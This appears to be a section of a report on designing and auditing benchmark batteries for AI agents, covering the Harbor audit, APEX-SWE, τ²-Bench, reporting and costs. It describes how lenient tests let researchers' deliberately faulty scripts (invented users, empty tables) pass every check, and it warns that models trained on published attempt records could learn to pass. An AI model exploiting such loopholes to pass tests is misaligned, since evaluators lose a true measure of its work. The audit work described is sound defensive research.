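Before a task enters the battery, people with the right background should solve it within any deadline it sets, using only the information and tools the agent gets. A reference solution isn't enough, because its writer may have known something the agent has to find out, such as a hidden rule or a traveller's wishes.

The share of people who must be able to solve a task should depend on what the battery tests. ARC-AGI-3 requires at least two of ten people to solve a game, and a game that only one person in five can solve would meet that requirement 62% of the time. This is acceptable for puzzles, but a battery of routine office work should require most qualified people to succeed. Otherwise a low score may mean only that the tasks are unusually hard.

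### Whether the scoring is sound

The Harbor audit shows how much work it takes to check scoring. Shi and colleagues began with 6,627 tasks and narrowed them down in stages:

| Stage | Tasks left |
|---|---|
| Tasks from 54 benchmarks | 6,627 |
| Three leading models succeeded in at most 6 of 18 attempts | 1,311 |
| An AI auditor accepted the task | 307 |
| Human reviewers accepted it | more than 110 |
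| Three senior reviewers selected it | 100 |
| It survived repair and another audit | 82 |

The auditor and the reviewers applied two criteria. First, the scoring must check everything the instructions require and nothing beyond what the instructions state or the environment implies. Second, the difficulty must come from the work itself rather than from unstated details of format or wording. One rejected task from Spider 2, a benchmark of database questions, had a reference answer computed with a faulty distance formula, so agents that used the correct formula failed.

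Filtering for difficulty raises the share of broken tasks, so we can't assume that a third of all benchmark tasks are broken just because about a third of the hardest candidates were. If 6% of the original pool were broken and no model could pass those tasks, they would make up about 30% of the 1,311 hard ones. The AI auditor had also removed three quarters of the hard tasks before any person saw them. It was stricter than Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model. Of the 74 tasks that both judged, the two disagreed on five, and each time the auditor rejected a task that Opus accepted.

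Starting with failures works well for finding tests that reject correct work, but much less well for finding tests that accept incorrect work. Agents tend to pass tasks with overly lenient tests, so the difficulty filter removes them. Shi and colleagues looked for undeserved passes among their last 100 candidates, but the filter had already removed most of the easily passed tasks.

Hua and colleagues looked for undeserved passes in all 25 public integration tasks of APEX-SWE, a software benchmark. They read the test code and found that in 13 tasks, an agent could submit altered data and still pass every test. In one of these, the agent has to upload a file of user records. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts for it. One uploaded invented users, one uploaded only the first row, and one uploaded scrambled email addresses. All three passed all six tests. After Hua and colleagues added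 a check that compares the uploaded rows with the original file, all three failed and the reference solution still passed. In another task, a script that never contacted the ticketing system and uploaded an empty table passed all 14 tests.

Errors of this kind were concentrated in tasks that output many records. Of the 13 faulty tasks, 11 output many records, while 10 of the 12 sound ones output a single record or value. A designer should therefore test each task with several deliberately wrong results and with correct ones reached by different routes, and include the task only if its scoring separates the wrong results from the correct ones.

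### Whether adapting improves the score

The designer also has to run the same agent with and without the chance to revise its plan, or with and without its observations. A few attempts at one task are too few to measure the difference precisely. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time when it can adapt and 30% when it can't, the difference has a standard error of about 19 points with ten attempts in each condition. Pooling the ten problems from one department, with ten attempts at each per condition, reduces the standard error to about 6 points.

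Adapting should help only in the versions that require it. In the version with no demand, a fixed plan should do about as well as an adaptive agent, or the comparison has no proper baseline. In versions with change, an agent that never reads the email about the new time should fail. If it passes, the change doesn't affect the score and the task belongs in another combination.

### Compact test sets

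Harbor-Index consists of the 82 tasks that remained after the Harbor audit, which come from 29 benchmarks. In the main Harbor experiments, running all 6,627 tasks once cost an average of more than $6,000 per combination of model and harness. A full run of Harbor-Index cost between $4 and $293, depending on the model and harness. That is at least 20 times cheaper, although the two sets of models differ.

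The scores are correspondingly less precise. GPT-5.5's best score of 28.0% has a 95% interval of roughly 18% to 38%, and its lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is six tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro is one of the nine models tested and also one of the three whose failures were used to select the hard tasks. Its score of 13.4% is probably lower than it would be if the tasks had been selected using other models' failures.

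Of the 82 tasks in Harbor-Index, 31 are on software, 16 on science, and 16 on knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. None comes from a benchmark with a simulated customer, because the Harbor experiments included no such benchmarks. The only source with events that happen by themselves is Gaia2, which supplies five tasks, presumably with the missing events restored.

Selecting tasks by difficulty can remove a rare form of interaction if current models handle it well. The telephone tasks in τ²-Bench, on which the best model scores 99.3%, would all be removed. That makes sense for tracking progress at the frontier, but a company checking whether its agent is reliable has to keep such tasks, because a new version may fail at something the old one could do. Random selection can also miss rare forms of interaction. If 1% of the tasks in a large pool involve another party, a random sample of 82 will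 include none of them about 44% of the time.

Selection by correlation has a different weakness. Shi and colleagues kept adding benchmarks whose model rankings they couldn't predict from the benchmarks already chosen. This should favour benchmarks that measure a rare ability, but it also favours those whose scores are mostly noise. CodePDE, which this method identified as informative, has only five tasks, so chance alone could explain why its ranking differs from the others.

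A small subset of a benchmark's tasks can closely reproduce the full ranking of systems while leaving out rare kinds of task. Shi and colleagues found that three tasks per benchmark were enough to produce rankings with an average correlation of 0.92 with the full rankings. If three tasks out of 100 are enough, leaving out the five that involve an unexpected change will hardly alter the ranking, even though those five may be the only evidence of how systems handle change. A designer who needs a compact set should first set a minimum number of tasks for each combination of demands, then select tasks that meet those minimums.

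### Renewing the tasks

Public tasks become less useful as tests as developers train on them. Harbor-Index is especially exposed because Shi and colleagues published its tasks with full records of the agents' attempts. This lets others check the work, but a later model trained on those records could learn how to pass. A battery can publish a few examples of each combination and keep the rest private, as ARC-AGI-3 does with most of its games.

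Keeping tasks private prevents outsiders from inspecting the scoring. Hua and colleagues found the faults in APEX-SWE only because its tests were public. By the time of their audit, the official copy was no longer accessible, so they used a copy on another site. Designers could let independent auditors check the private tasks without publishing them, and should store every retired version so that others can still examine old results.

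New tasks take less work to produce when a program can generate them. τ²-Bench, for example, generates tasks by combining small faults in a simulated phone. The designer can vary the booking rule, the traveller's wishes and the time of the email in the same way. But an agent that has trained on thousands of such combinations may learn patterns specific to the generator, so each new version also needs some problems that people wrote from scratch. Generated tasks have to pass the same admission checks as other tasks.

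Scores on the old and new versions aren't directly comparable, even if the designers only repaired faulty tasks. To link the versions, the designers can run several agents on both. Suppose these agents average 60% on the old version and 52% on the new one. An agent that scores 58% on the new version would have scored about 66% on the old. This estimate assumes that the new version is harder by the same amount for every agent, which is implausible for scores near 0% or 100%. The designers can also check the link with a set of private tasks that stays in both versions, as long as nobody trains on those tasks.

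### What a report should contain

A report on the company's agent could look like this. The numbers are invented, and the intervals treat the 400 tasks as independent.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Handles routine requests from five departments |
| System | Model, harness, versions, reasoning effort, time and step limits |
| Pass rate, first attempt | 62% (57% to 67%) |
| Effect of using feedback | −4 points (−14 to +6) |
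| Effect of unknown rules | −18 points (−28 to −8) |
| Effect of another party | −12 points (−22 to −2) |
| Effect of change | −21 points (−31 to −11) |
| Passed on all three attempts | 45% |
| Cost | $2.10 per attempt |
| Not tested | Phone calls, requests from two people who disagree, changes after the work is finished |

An overall score would hide the most useful results. On Claw-Eval's general tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked seventh of 14 models by the share of tasks it passed on all three attempts, but it tied for second in the consultations. A company that needs an agent to advise clients would choose differently from a company that needs one to update records.

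Reports of results should include the reasoning effort setting because its effect varies widely between models. Ye and colleagues found that moving from low to high effort raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's all-k success on general tasks by 23.6 points and GPT-5.4's by at most 3.7 points. Cost can depend as much on the harness as on the model. On Harbor-Index, Kimi K2.6 passed 6.1% of the tasks for $191 in Claude Code and 8.5% for $33 in Terminus-2, although the way the researchers accessed the model may have inflated the $191 figure.

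For tasks with another party, the report should score the quality of the agent's questions separately from the result. Across 13 models, Ye and colleagues found that all-k success had almost no correlation with consultation length (0.07) but a strong correlation with how precise and well ordered the agent's questions were (0.87). Part of the second correlation arises because the scoring of these tasks also rewards good questioning. With separate scores, readers could see whether better questions led to better advice.

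The list of what the battery didn't test should separate evaluation gaps from scope boundaries. If the claim covers phone requests but the battery has none, that is an evaluation gap, and the designer has to add some or narrow the claim. If the claim doesn't cover phone requests, their absence is a scope boundary, and the designer lists it only so that readers don't extend the result to them.

### Whether such a battery costs too much

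Most organisations that develop agents can afford to run the battery. One pass through 400 tasks costs about $250 at the rate in Claw-Eval's fault experiments (about 62 cents per attempt), and about $1,400 at the highest rate on Harbor-Index (about $3.60 per task). Three attempts per task would cost between $750 and $4,300. A university group might have to use only 25 tasks per combination, which halves the cost but raises the standard error of an effect from 5 to 7 points.

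Building the battery is a more serious burden. Showing that each of the 400 versions can be solved takes 600 hours alone, if three people spend half an hour on each. To check the simulated user, people have to play the other party once in each of the 200 versions that need one, which takes about 31 more hours at the pace of the τ-bench studies. The designers also have to write 50 problems, build the environments and replace old tasks. A small group can hardly do this alone, but several companies or a public institute could share the work, as more than a hundred contributors did for Harbor.

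Developers can also reduce the work by narrowing the claim to agents whose surroundings don't change while they work. Only three demands then remain, and the same eight combinations test all three without mixing any effects together. Developers can also run the full battery only on models that did well on static questions, which are cheaper to run.

The money needed to build an interactive battery would buy far more static questions. That is a good reason for a company not to build one if it makes no claim about interactive work. But a company that uses an agent to deal with customers is already relying on the claim that the agent can do such work. Without interactive tasks, it will find out whether that claim is true only once customers are using the agent.
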